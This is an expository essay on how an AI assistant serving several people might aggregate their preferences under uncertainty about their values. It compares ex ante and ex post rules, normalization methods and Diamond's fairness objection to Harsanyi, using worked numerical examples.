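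The m and m′ case contains most of the proof. Suppose a rule selects m′ under hypothesis 1. Hypothesis 2 only swaps A's and B's utilities, so a rule that ignores who is who must select m′ there too. It must then also select m′ before a fair coin toss between the hypotheses. But before the toss, m is better for both people, so the rule must select m alone. This is a contradiction, so the rule can't select m′ under hypothesis 1. With more people, you rotate everyone's utilities through all the positions and average the results. Each option then gives everyone the same average utility, so the option with the greatest sum is best for all of them.

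This result for the sum depends on averaging over uncertainty. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos also consider people who have no probabilities and judge each option by the worst it might give them. The minimum is then the only rule that passes the corresponding test, and the sum fails it. The sum selects m under each hypothesis, 90 to 89, but it selects m′ when applied to worst-case utilities, which are 9 for each person under m and 25 under m′. An AI that is too unsure to put probabilities on its value hypotheses therefore can't assume that the order doesn't matter when it adds people's utilities.

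### Curvature

The square-root rule counts a gain for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. This makes the rule concave, meaning that its value for the average of two lists of utilities is at least as high as the average of its values for the two lists. The minimum is concave too. For any concave W, Jensen's inequality says that

Σₕ p(h) W( U(1,h,x), …, U(n,h,x) ) ≤ W( Σₕ p(h) U(1,h,x), …, Σₕ p(h) U(n,h,x) )

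so an option's ex post value can never exceed its ex ante value. This alone wouldn't change any ranking, since subtracting the same amount from every option leaves their order alone. But the shortfall is larger for options whose utilities swing more. With square roots, going from ex ante to ex post costs m about 1.42 and m′ only 0.34, which is more than enough to wipe out m's small lead.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of rules in which a single number, p, controls the curvature:

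( (u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls to 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Ex ante, every rule in the family scores m at 45 and m′ at 44.5, because A and B have equal expectations under each. Ex post, m scores 36 and m′ scores 42.25 at p = ½, and they score 27 and 40 at p = 0. Even at p = 0.95, where the rule is almost a plain average, m′ leads by 44.3 to 44.2. The ranking switches this close to p = 1 because m leads by only 0.5 there. If that lead were larger, the switch would come at a lower p.

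Ex post aggregation also requires the rule's designer to decide how much better one outcome is for the group than another, not just which is better. For two people with positive utilities, the product and the geometric mean rank all settled outcomes identically, so they also give identical ex ante rankings, but their ex post rankings can differ. Suppose one option gives both people 1 or both people 9, with even chances, and another gives both of them 6 for certain. The expected product is 41 for the gamble and 36 for the certain option, while the expected geometric mean is 5 for the gamble and 6 for the certain option. A careless choice such as the raw product can therefore make the AI gamble when everyone prefers the certain option.

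### Whether people's values move together

Suppose each of two people has an even chance of getting 1 or 0 from some option, depending on what they would want on reflection. The AI may think their values match, so both get 1 or both get 0. It may think their values are opposed, so exactly one gets 1. Or it may think one person's values carry no information about the other's.

| How the values vary | Expected utilities | Expected sum | Expected product | Expected minimum |
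|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independently | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Oppositely | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ex ante method can't distinguish the three cases, just as Harsanyi's premises couldn't distinguish the equal coin toss from the unequal one. It needs only a separate probability distribution for each person. An ex post rule such as the product or the minimum needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values.

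This can decide the Saturday plan. So far, we have assumed that Maya and Tom were either both being polite or both sincere, but perhaps only one of them was being polite. If it was Maya, they would both love the concert, and if it was Tom, they would both hate it. Suppose the chance that each of them was being polite is still one half, so that their expected utilities don't change, and let q be the probability that exactly one of them was. The two ways for that to happen are then equally likely, so the concert's expected minimum is 5q, compared with 4 for dinner. An assistant that uses the minimum ex post should therefore book the concert only if it is more than 80% sure that exactly one of its users was being polite.

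An AI that studies its users one at a time may have no evidence about how their idealized preferences are correlated. The amount of information needed also grows quickly with the number of people. With ten people and two possible sets of values for each, the ex ante method needs only ten probabilities, but a full joint distribution needs 1,023. Some structure will usually help, because uncertainty about different people often has a common source. For example, if the AI is unsure whether reflection generally makes people more adventurous, that doubt links its guesses about everybody.

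Some ex post rules don't need the joint distribution. The expected sum of square roots is A's expected square root plus B's, so it depends only on each person's own distribution. It is higher for m′ than for m because the square root penalizes uncertainty in each person's outcome, regardless of any inequality between them. Suppose m gave A and B either 9 each or 81 each, and m′ gave them either 25 each or 64 each. The two would always be equal, and both would still expect more from m, but the square-root rule would still score m at 12 and m′ at 13. The minimum and the geometric mean do respond to inequality here, since both favour m, 45 to 44.5, once A and B always do equally well.

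### One run or many

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to train AI systems for several users also have to pick an order, and they haven't agreed on one. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. With several users, each run produces one reward for each user, and the runs may differ by chance.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine the users' rewards in each run and then average over runs. They compare a policy that gives the rewards (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance to one that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The first policy has the higher geometric mean of expected rewards, but the geometric mean of its actual rewards is always 0, and they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time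 Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, average each user's rewards first and then combine them. They criticize Fan and colleagues' approach because, they argue, maximizing expected welfare can't guarantee fairness when the rule is nonlinear. This objection is weak because nonlinearity explains why the two orders differ but doesn't show which is fair. Their own objective would also rank the first policy above the second, even though the first always leaves one user with nothing. The real disagreement is over whether an equal chance has value in itself, as Diamond thought.

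Averaging first has a computational advantage. Fan and colleagues prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods among people. The ex ante version, which averages first, is easier because a lottery over lopsided divisions counts as an even division.

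*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* reports that, as a rule of thumb, combining first suits a single run, and averaging first suits a system that will run many times and accumulate rewards. This makes sense when each run has a fresh random outcome, since a user who gets nothing today may get everything tomorrow. But uncertainty about values carries over from one run to the next. If Maya was being polite this Saturday, she was probably being polite about every Saturday. Although the AI's odds are even, booking the concert every Saturday for a year will give one of the two 52 good weekends and the other none.

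Repetition can still help if the assistant varies what it does. If it alternates between the concert and the hike, each person gets 10 every second week under either hypothesis. If utilities add up over weeks, both average 5 per week, which is better than dinner whichever order is used. So an assistant planning many Saturdays has less need to settle which order is right than one planning a single Saturday, provided it keeps track of whose turn it is.

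### Choosing before or after learning more

An AI can often learn more about people's values before it acts. Myerson studied social choices made before an uncertainty is resolved and those made afterwards.

In his framework, a choice problem S is a set of lists of utilities that the group could achieve. The set is convex, so it contains every average of its members, and throwing utility away is always possible. A choice function f selects one list from each problem. Now suppose the group will face problem S with probability λ and problem T otherwise. It could plan ahead, deciding now what to do in each case. The lists of expected utilities that such plans can produce make up a new problem, λS + (1 − λ)T. Or it could wait, see which problem arises, and apply f to that one. Myerson's linearity condition says that the timing makes no difference:

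f( λS + (1 − λ)T ) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T)

The left side is the result of planning ahead, and the right side is what people can expect from waiting. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, interprets the condition as requiring ex ante and ex post evaluation to give the same result.

Myerson's first theorem is that a linear choice function that satisfies the Pareto principle must be utilitarian, meaning it always selects a list with the greatest weighted sum, using the same weights for every problem. Linearity also limits how the function can break ties between lists with the greatest sum. For two people, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show that the functions that satisfy both conditions are exactly the utilitarian ones with what they call "egalitarian tie-breaking".

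His second theorem weakens linearity to concavity, under which planning ahead may make a difference but never leaves anyone with less than they could expect from waiting:

f( λS + (1 − λ)T ) ≥ λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T), for each person

A choice function that satisfies concavity, the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives (removing options it didn't select doesn't change what it selects) must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian function raises everyone together to the highest level they can share.

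Suppose the assistant has one hour to spend on errands for Maya and Tom. The full hour is worth 12 to one of them and 4 to the other, and part of an hour is worth proportionally less. Each is equally likely to be the one who values it more, and the assistant will find out which before it starts. A utilitarian assistant gives that person the whole hour, whether it decides before or after finding out, so each of them expects 6. An egalitarian assistant that decides after finding out gives 15 minutes to the person who values the hour more and 45 to the other, so each gets 3. If it decides before finding out, it can equalize their expectations instead, in which case it makes the same plan as the utilitarian and each expects 6.

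This is what Myerson meant when he wrote that under a concave rule "all individuals would agree that earlier (planned-ahead) choices yield better outcomes". Under other rules they might not agree. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Maya and Tom can divide 2 units of utility as they like or must accept 1.5 for her and 0.5 for him. If the assistant waits for the toss and then maximizes the product of their utilities, they divide the 2 units evenly in the first case, so Maya expects 1.25 and Tom 0.75. If it plans ahead by maximizing the product of their expected utilities, it gives Tom more of the 2 units to make up for his smaller share in the other case, and each expects 1, so Maya would want the assistant to wait and Tom would want it to plan ahead.

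The egalitarian assistant has a different problem. Once it learns that Maya values the hour more, its own rule requires it to abandon its plan and take 45 minutes back from her. Prettenthaler describes a similar reversal, in which a society of two faces a 5% risk of disaster. The plan with the best minimum expected utility, 525, gives the two people 1,000 and 400 if the disaster strikes. But after a disaster the society could switch to transfers that give each of them 500, which the minimum rule would then favor.

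He points out that an egalitarian can avoid this by using the ex post method from the start. The original plan's expected minimum is only 495, compared with 500 for a plan that includes the transfers, so the society chooses a plan it will want to keep. Keeping to one's plans is therefore a weaker requirement than linearity. The ex post method still has a serious drawback in the errands example, where the assistant plans to give Maya and Tom 3 each and does so, although both would have preferred the plan from which they expected 6.

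The two methods also differ over whether the assistant should learn who values the hour more before dividing it. If it doesn't know, it will give Maya and Tom 30 minutes each, and each would expect 4. If it learns first, an egalitarian assistant that uses the ex ante method and can't commit itself in advance will give them only 3 each. By its own standard, it does better to stay ignorant, and Maya and Tom would agree. The ex post assistant scores acting in ignorance at 2, because the 30-minute split gives one person 6 and the other 2, and it scores learning first at 3. A rule that can favor ignorance is seriously defective for an AI that is supposed to keep studying what people would want on reflection, and the ex ante method has this defect unless the AI adds up utilities or can bind itself to a plan.

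## Fixing the scale: normalizing before or after averaging

The utilities in the Saturday table were on a common scale by stipulation, but an AI would have to build one. With two people and two hypotheses, it needs to set four units, one for each person under each hypothesis. The zeros don't matter if the AI adds utilities, since moving a zero changes every option's total by the same amount.

### Probability times scale

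Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, consider an AI that is unsure what humanity would want after idealization. Let R(h) be the gap between the best and worst outcomes on whatever scale the AI uses for hypothesis h, and let N(h,x) be the utility of x after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. The expected utility of x is then

Σₕ p(h) R(h) N(h,x) + a constant

The constant is the same for every option, so the AI's choices depend on p(h) and R(h) only through their product. Fallenstein and Stiennon divide each hypothesis's product by the sum of all the products and call the result the hypothesis's "loudness".

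Suppose the AI is 80% sure that Maya would want the concert on reflection and 20% sure that she would want the hike. If the concert-lover's scale runs from 0 to 10 and the hiker's from 0 to 40, both options have an expected value of 8. An AI with even odds and equal scales would make the same choices. A bet on which Maya is real wouldn't reveal the difference, because the AI would value a prize for the hiker on the hiker's scale. So even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't determine what the AI does until someone also chooses the scales, and Fallenstein and Stiennon see no general grounds for saying that a person's preferences are twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

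If we fix the scale by giving something familiar the same value under every hypothesis, the result depends on what we pick. Suppose an hour of music is worth four hours outdoors to Maya under one hypothesis and a quarter of an hour under the other, and the two are equally likely. If an hour outdoors always counts as 1, an hour of music is worth 2.125 on average. If an hour of music always counts as 1, an hour outdoors is worth 2.125 on average. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* addresses the same problem in comparisons between humans and other animals. It argues for fixing the value of human welfare, because we understand the value of welfare through our own experiences. The AI has no such obvious reference point for the two hypotheses about Maya, unless it has reason to think that some good, such as relief from a headache, matters equally to her under both.

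### What range and variance normalization favour

Without such an anchor, the AI can set the units from the shape of each utility function. Range normalization gives the worst option 0 and the best 1:

N(x) = (U(x) − lowest U) / (highest U − lowest U)

Adding the results across people gives relative utilitarianism, which the economist Florian Brandl has adapted to people with different beliefs. Variance normalization instead divides each utility function by its standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their average.

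Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty also need to normalize scales. Someone unsure which moral theory is true may want to weight each theory's verdict by its probability, but each theory has its own unit of value. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) treats this as formally the same problem as comparing preferences across people, and defends variance normalization for both.

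The two methods differ most when one person's preferences are polarized and another's are selective. Take ten options:

| Person | Utilities | Standard deviation | Best minus worst, by range | Best minus worst, by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized | five at 1, five at 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Selective | one at 1, eight at 0.5, one at 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 4.47 |

Range normalization favours the polarized person, who puts a full unit of weight behind their preference in 25 of the 45 pairs of options, while the selective person does so in only one. Variance normalization compensates by giving more weight to the selective person's rare strong preferences.

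Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example of how badly range normalization can go wrong. Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory that classes every act as either permissible or forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. After range normalization, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001%.

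Their case for variance normalization rests on what they call equal say. They treat a person's utilities as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. Complete indifference corresponds to the line on which all coordinates are equal, and a person's say is their distance from that line. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. But if distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalization instead. They also argue from voting power that only variance normalization makes a small increase in a theory's probability equally valuable by every theory's own standard.

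Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, is less sure. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he calls range normalization the "dumbest" method but finds that it has the best formal properties. Variance depends on how you count the options. Suppose Maya and Tom were being polite, so that the concert and the hike tie. If the assistant lists two identical performances of the concert as separate options, Maya's standard deviation rises from 4.11 to 4.24 and Tom's falls to 4.09. The hike now wins, 2.44 to 2.36, though only the list has changed. The duplicate doesn't affect range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can reply that the AI should weight options by their prior probability instead of counting them, but they would then have to justify those weights.

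### Best and worst of what?

Range normalization also needs a set of options from which to take the best and the worst, either the current menu or everything that might ever be on offer. With only two options on the menu, normalizing over the menu becomes majority voting, since each person gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. If Maya ranks three plans A, B, C, Tom ranks them B, C, A and Priya ranks them C, A, B, then in pairwise votes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical normalization over the menu can produce cycles like this.

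Plans that nobody would choose can also change the outcome. Adding karaoke, worth 0 to Maya and −10 to Tom, to the Saturday menu doubles Tom's range. His preference for the hike over the concert shrinks to half a unit while Maya's opposite preference stays at one, so the concert now beats the hike by 1.5 to 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest leaving an option out when measuring the spread if another option is better for someone and worse for no one. This excludes karaoke, since the hike is better for Tom and no worse for Maya.

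Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show what each choice of set commits you to. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of apparently mild conditions. Two of them limit what information the group ranking may use. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ranking not depend on people's preferences about options outside the menu. Menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating, requires that removing one option not change how the others rank. Peitler and Schlag keep both conditions and show that no rule can meet them if the group ranking must also have vNM form, satisfy strict Pareto, and not depend on who holds which preferences.

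They then weaken one information condition at a time, using a notion of comparability. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person would be indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, so that it is neither better nor worse than everything in the set for anyone. Two theorems follow, provided there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people:

- If menu independence holds only for the removal of comparable options, the AI must add utilities normalized over the menu.
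- If the AI may ignore preferences about options outside the menu only when those options are comparable, it must add utilities normalized over all possible options.

Karaoke can change the result under menu normalization because it isn't comparable: it is worse for Tom than anything else on the list.

An example that Peitler and Schlag borrow supports normalizing over more than the menu of available options. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which y cures and x doesn't. Normalized over the menu of x and y, x wins 4 to 1. Suppose we also include four possible but unavailable outcomes, in each of which a different one of the other children dies instead. The extra toy then becomes a tiny part of each of those children's ranges, and y wins, roughly 5 to 4. This is a strong reason for an AI to normalize over all possible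 options, and doing so would also prevent the cycles. The drawback is that the ends of each scale will then be the best and worst possible futures, which the AI knows least about.

### Bargaining without a common scale

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a method that needs no common unit. They treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and apply John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, with each theory's probability as its bargaining weight. With value hypotheses in place of theories, the AI picks the option or lottery that maximizes

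Πₕ ( U(h,x) − d(h) )^p(h)

where Π means "multiply together" and d(h) is the utility under h if the parties fail to agree. Doubling the scale for one hypothesis multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the units drop out.

However, the zero point of each scale now matters. It represents what would happen without agreement, but no fact settles what that would be, because bargaining between hypotheses is only a metaphor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result for each party, a lottery over the parties' favourites, and a fixed default such as doing nothing. These zero points can lead to different choices.

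The bargaining method's recommendations also depend on how you divide up decisions. Suppose Jenny thinks two moral theories are equally likely and faces two choices, whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The theories disagree on both. Almost all of the stakes lie in the donation under the utilitarian theory and in the killing under the common-sense theory. If Jenny considers the choices together, the method recommends the obvious compromise, which is to let two die and fund the work on extinction. If she considers them separately, it recommends tossing a coin for each. This is one of two reasons why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected value with a normalized scale. The other is that bargaining favours compromise in a way they find undesirable. If value is proportional to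 money spent, the method rates tossing a weighted coin for a whole charity budget as equal to splitting the budget between two causes.

An AI that serves several people can bargain by averaging over the hypotheses about each person and then multiplying the averages. It then never has to compare Maya's preferences with Tom's, but it still has to compare the preferences of the two possible Mayas. To avoid both comparisons, it must treat every possible version of every person as a separate party.

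### Ann, Al and Bea

An AI that stays with relative utilitarianism still has to decide when to normalize. It can normalize each person's utilities under each hypothesis and then average across hypotheses, or it can average first and then normalize each person's expected utilities. Suppose there are two options, x and y. The AI assigns probability 0.6 to Ann favouring x and 0.4 to her favouring y, and it assigns the same probabilities for Al. It is sure that Bea would favour y.

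| | x, normalizing first | y, normalizing first | x, averaging first | y, averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Al | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bea | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |

Both methods add up people's utilities, so once the scales are set, the AI can average and combine in either order. But setting the scales after averaging instead of before reverses the result. If the AI normalizes first, a person's expected utilities span the full range from 0 to 1 only if the hypotheses about them share a best option and a worst one. Ann's span only 0.2, so normalizing after averaging stretches them fivefold. Peitler and Schlag's theorems don't decide between the methods because they take preferences as given. You can apply them to Ann's preferences under each hypothesis or to her averaged preferences.

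The case for averaging first is that Ann and Al shouldn't have less influence than Bea just because an AI is less certain about what they want. If all three voted based on the AI's present evidence, x would win. Normalizing first could also be systematically unfair, since an AI will be least certain about people whose language or way of life is rare in its data, and those people would influence its choices least.

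But averaging first makes the outcome depend on tiny differences in probability. If the probability that Ann and Al favour x falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the totals change from 2–1 for x to 3–0 for y. If we normalize first, x's total falls only from 1.02 to 0.98.

Averaging first can cause a worse problem in a larger group, where the AI may choose an option that has a lower sum of normalized utilities under every hypothesis. Take five people like Ann and two like Bea, and suppose the AI knows that exactly three of the five favour x but has no idea which three. Each of the five then favours x with probability 0.6, so averaging first makes x win 5 to 2. But whichever three favour x, four of the seven people favour y, so y is better under every hypothesis. Normalizing first makes y win 4 to 3, which is also the score under every hypothesis.

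For anyone who accepts statewise dominance, I think this settles the matter where the uncertainty is only the AI's ignorance. Normalizing first doesn't make Ann count for less. She has a full unit at stake under either hypothesis, and her expected utilities are close together because the AI barely knows which option would serve her. The remedy is to learn more about her. Fallenstein and Stiennon note that an AI unsure about preferences can do this, whereas no research will show which side is "right" in a real conflict of interest.

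The conclusion changes if Ann would still be torn after more reflection. Suppose she would settle on a mild preference for x, and the AI's 0.6 and 0.4 describe that preference rather than the odds of two stronger ones. Those numbers are then her utilities, and relative utilitarianism stretches them as it does anyone's. In Yudkowsky's terms, the AI has to know whether the numbers reflect spread or something closer to muddle.

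### Normalizing once or case by case

Normalizing under each hypothesis also has a drawback, because it erases any difference in how much a person would care. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Maya would love the concert, with 10 units at stake, and a 60% chance that she would slightly prefer the hike, with 1 unit at stake, and that the AI has real evidence for the 10-to-1 ratio. Normalizing under each hypothesis gives the hike 0.6 and the concert 0.4. The AI could instead divide Maya's scores by her average range, 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, which gives the concert 0.87 and the hike 0.13. Ann's range is the same under both hypotheses, so dividing by her average range gives the same result as normalizing under each hypothesis and avoids the fivefold stretch.

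In a discussion of factual uncertainty, Armstrong notes that dividing a utility function once by its expected range is not the same as dividing it separately in each case and then averaging, because the average of a set of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. He was answering a question from Wei Dai about moral theories whose stakes grow with the size of the universe. If you normalize such a theory once, while unsure of the size, it will determine nearly all your decisions if you then learn that the universe is huge, and lose nearly all its influence if you learn that it is small. Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, had raised a similar worry about a model in which moral theories trade votes like delegates in a parliament. Delegates who care most about vast futures would trade their votes in small universes for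 votes in large ones, and would have few votes left if our universe turned out to be small.

The same thing happens to Maya on a smaller scale. If the AI normalizes once and then learns that she loves concerts, her range is 10 / 4.6, or about 2.2, compared with 1 for anyone whose values were certain from the start. If it learns that she hardly cares either way, her range is about 0.2. Her say equals other people's only on average, before the AI learns which values she has. Normalizing each case separately gives her an equal say whatever the AI learns.

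Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention an objection to giving theories an equal say, which is that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. By the same reasoning, nobody owes the two possible Mayas equal treatment, so fairness gives no reason to discard evidence that one of them would care more. But there will be only one real Maya, and if we normalize to be fair to her, giving her an equal say on average may not be enough.

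## Diamond's objection: is an equal chance worth something?

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi's theorem uses an example with two people, A and B. An indivisible good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. Policy u gives the good to A for certain. Policy f gives it to A if a fair coin lands heads and to B if it lands tails.

| | A, heads | B, heads | A, tails | B, tails | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
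|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two utilities add up to 1 whatever happens, so an AI that maximizes their sum has no reason to choose f over u. Diamond thought f was better because it gives B a "fair shake". According to Mongin and Pivato, Strotz had used much the same example a few years earlier as a paradox about just distributions of income, and Diamond turned it against Harsanyi.

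The judgement is old. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the victims should have been picked by lot, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. The worry about partiality doesn't by itself support Diamond, since someone who cares only about total utility can also want to keep prejudice out of the choice. Diamond needs the stronger claim that an equal chance is worth something even when nobody is prejudiced.

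### Which premise has to go

Diamond rejected Harsanyi's second premise, that the group ranking must satisfy the vNM conditions. He objected to independence, the condition about mixing the same thing into two lotteries. Suppose the group is indifferent between A getting the good and B getting it. If we mix each option with a 50% chance that A gets the good, the first becomes u, where A gets it for certain, and the second becomes f, where A and B have equal chances. Independence then requires the group to be indifferent between u and f.

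Statewise dominance leads to the same conclusion, so giving up expected utility for the group isn't enough to escape it. On heads, u and f have the same result. On tails, u gives the good to A and f gives it to B, and a group that treats the two people alike finds these results equally good. So f is as good as u however the coin lands, and a rule that satisfies dominance must rank them equally. This uses dominance for ties, which Mongin and Pivato derive from the usual version by a continuity argument. Diamond's example therefore also counts against egalitarians who combine people first. For example, an AI that takes the expected minimum scores both policies at 0.

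Someone who wants to keep dominance can say that the results on heads differ, because A wins a fair toss under f but is simply favoured under u. If B minds not having had a chance, B's utility under u should be below 0, and even a plain sum will favour f. But this only changes the example, since Diamond's numbers are supposed to include everything that A and B care about, and he claims that f is still better. *Fairness and risk attitudes* notes that writers who explored this view have merely relaxed dominance as a requirement on the group, which gives rules averse to inequality in people's expected good.

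Diamond's objection also requires more information than adding utilities does. Sen pointed out that adding utilities only requires comparing gains, such as how much the good would add for A and for B. Diamond must also compare levels, because B's claim to a fair shake depends on B being worse off without the good than A is with it.

### A rule that favours the toss

The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one present and two children. She would rather draw at random than give it directly to either child. Machina thought this preference rational, though expected utility theory can't represent it. But after the draw picks a child, she can hand over the present or draw again. If drawing was better the first time, it seems to be better now, so she keeps drawing and neither child ever gets the present.

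Epstein and Segal constructed a rule that favours the first draw without calling for a second. They replace independence with two weaker conditions:

- *Randomization preference.* Suppose the group is indifferent between two lotteries, but at least one person prefers the first and at least one prefers the second. Then a fair coin toss between the lotteries is better than either.
- *Mixture symmetry.* If the group is indifferent between two lotteries, then a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second is as good as the reverse. Otherwise the group would be favouring one side after judging the competing claims to be equal.

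They keep vNM preferences for individuals, strict Pareto and a continuity condition. Together, these assumptions hold if and only if the group ranking follows a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each of them and favours an average of two equally good lists over either list. For two people with expected utilities a and b, the simplest version that treats them alike is

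W(a, b) = c(a² + b²) + 2ab

where c is at least 0 and less than 1. At c = 1 this would be the square of the sum, which ranks options just as the sum does. Lower values of c penalize inequality between the two expectations more heavily.

Take c = 0.5. Policy u has expected utilities of 1 and 0 and scores 0.5. Policy f has 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so f wins. The rule also gives up some total utility for a fair toss. If the good were worth more to A than to B, maximizing total utility would mean giving it to A, but this rule prefers a fair toss unless the good is worth at least about 1.55 times as much to A as to B.

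However, unlike a sum, the quadratic rule needs a meaningful zero for each person. An option that gives A 1.2 and B 0 scores 0.72, just below f's 0.75. If we add 10 to every utility, the same option scores 336.72 and f scores 330.75, so the ranking reverses. Epstein and Segal assume for this version that it makes sense to say one person is twice as well off as another. An AI that builds its scales by normalization would have to justify its zeros as well as its units.

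To avoid a second toss, the AI must score its whole plan, including the branch that did not happen. Suppose the coin has landed heads. If the AI now gives A the good, and would have given it to B on tails, each person had a chance of one half, and the plan scores 0.75. If the AI instead tosses again after heads, A's chance was one quarter and B's was three quarters, and the plan scores 0.6875. The AI should therefore give A the good without tossing again.

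Epstein and Segal give an example in which keeping to the plan is harder. Two people compete for one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them. There are also two units of money to divide, and for each person the first is worth 2 and the second adds 1. If the group maximizes the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 7. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, so the product is 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would leave them with 10 and 3, and raise the product to 30. An AI that applied the rule afresh would therefore take the winner's money, just as the egalitarian assistant took back most of Maya's hour. But over the whole plan, this switch lowers the winner's expectation from 7 to 6 and raises the loser's from 7 to 7.5, so the product falls from 49 to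 45.

The drawback is that two groups with identical options may have to choose differently because one of them held a toss earlier. A consequentialist, in the economist Peter Hammond's sense of someone who ignores options that are no longer available, won't accept this. Epstein and Segal reply that ignoring the past leads to endless tossing, and that a decision-maker who overturned its own lotteries would lose credibility. Their reply is convincing if you already think the first toss was worth holding.

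### Harsanyi's replies

In the title of a 1975 paper, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists had "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought that someone who ranks options for a group should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice. Sen answered that this takes for granted what those standards are. People can use Diamond's example to test whether they accept the vNM conditions for groups, so Harsanyi can't dismiss the example by assuming those conditions.

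A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defended the sum without assuming that the group has vNM preferences. The commenter required only that, whatever the probabilities of the choices the AI might face, no other way of combining preferences should give everyone a higher expected utility. Suppose plan P is worth 0 to Maya and 4 to Tom, plan Q is worth 1 to each, and plan R is worth 4 to Maya and 0 to Tom. The assistant is equally likely to face a choice between P and Q or a choice between Q and R. If it maximizes the lower of their two utilities, it always picks Q, and each has an expected utility of 1. If it maximizes the sum, it picks P in the first case and R in the second, and each has an expected utility of 2.

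This is a good objection to applying the minimum one choice at a time, but not to Diamond, because an assistant that applies the minimum to the expected utilities of whole plans would also choose P in the first case and R in the second. Epstein and Segal's rule, which also scores whole plans, gives the same choices.

Harsanyi's other reply was that nature has already held a lottery, the "great lottery of life", in which A and B each might have had the other's place. He asked why a lottery run by a bureaucrat should be fairer than that one. Grant and colleagues (2010), whom Mongin and Pivato cite, answer that lotteries over who you are and lotteries over what you get shouldn't have to satisfy the same conditions. If so, an equal chance of having been born as A needn't make up for having no chance of the good.

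Epstein and Segal accept part of Harsanyi's point, agreeing that society has no reason to reallocate people's genes at random after birth, since nature has already done so once. Their rule calls for a toss only when the group is indifferent between the options, and people may no longer have equal claims after a natural lottery. In another example, transplants have become free and safe, and someone's organ fails. Society could leave that person with the failed organ or pick someone at random who must swap with them. Both policies give the same sum, but Epstein and Segal's rule rejects the second draw if we start counting before the organ failed.

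But Epstein and Segal's model doesn't specify the time from which to judge people's chances. Suppose the army must draft one of two people who are alike except that one has green eyes and the other blue. Judged from before they were born, a rule of drafting the green-eyed person gives each an equal chance of avoiding the draft, but judged from now, it gives the green-eyed person no chance. Epstein and Segal say that the right time depends on whether society is indifferent between drafting the two, which they leave open. So they show that you can value fair lotteries consistently, but not which natural accidents count as fair lotteries.

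### Equal prospects or equal results

In Diamond's example, someone who cares only about equality of results is indifferent between u and f. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) constructed a case in which the two kinds of equality favour opposite options. Option e always gives 3 to A and 1 to B. Option e′ gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other, and a fair coin decides who gets which.

| | Expected utilities of A and B | Gap between them after the toss |
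|---|---|---|
| e | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| e′ | 2 and 2 | 4 |

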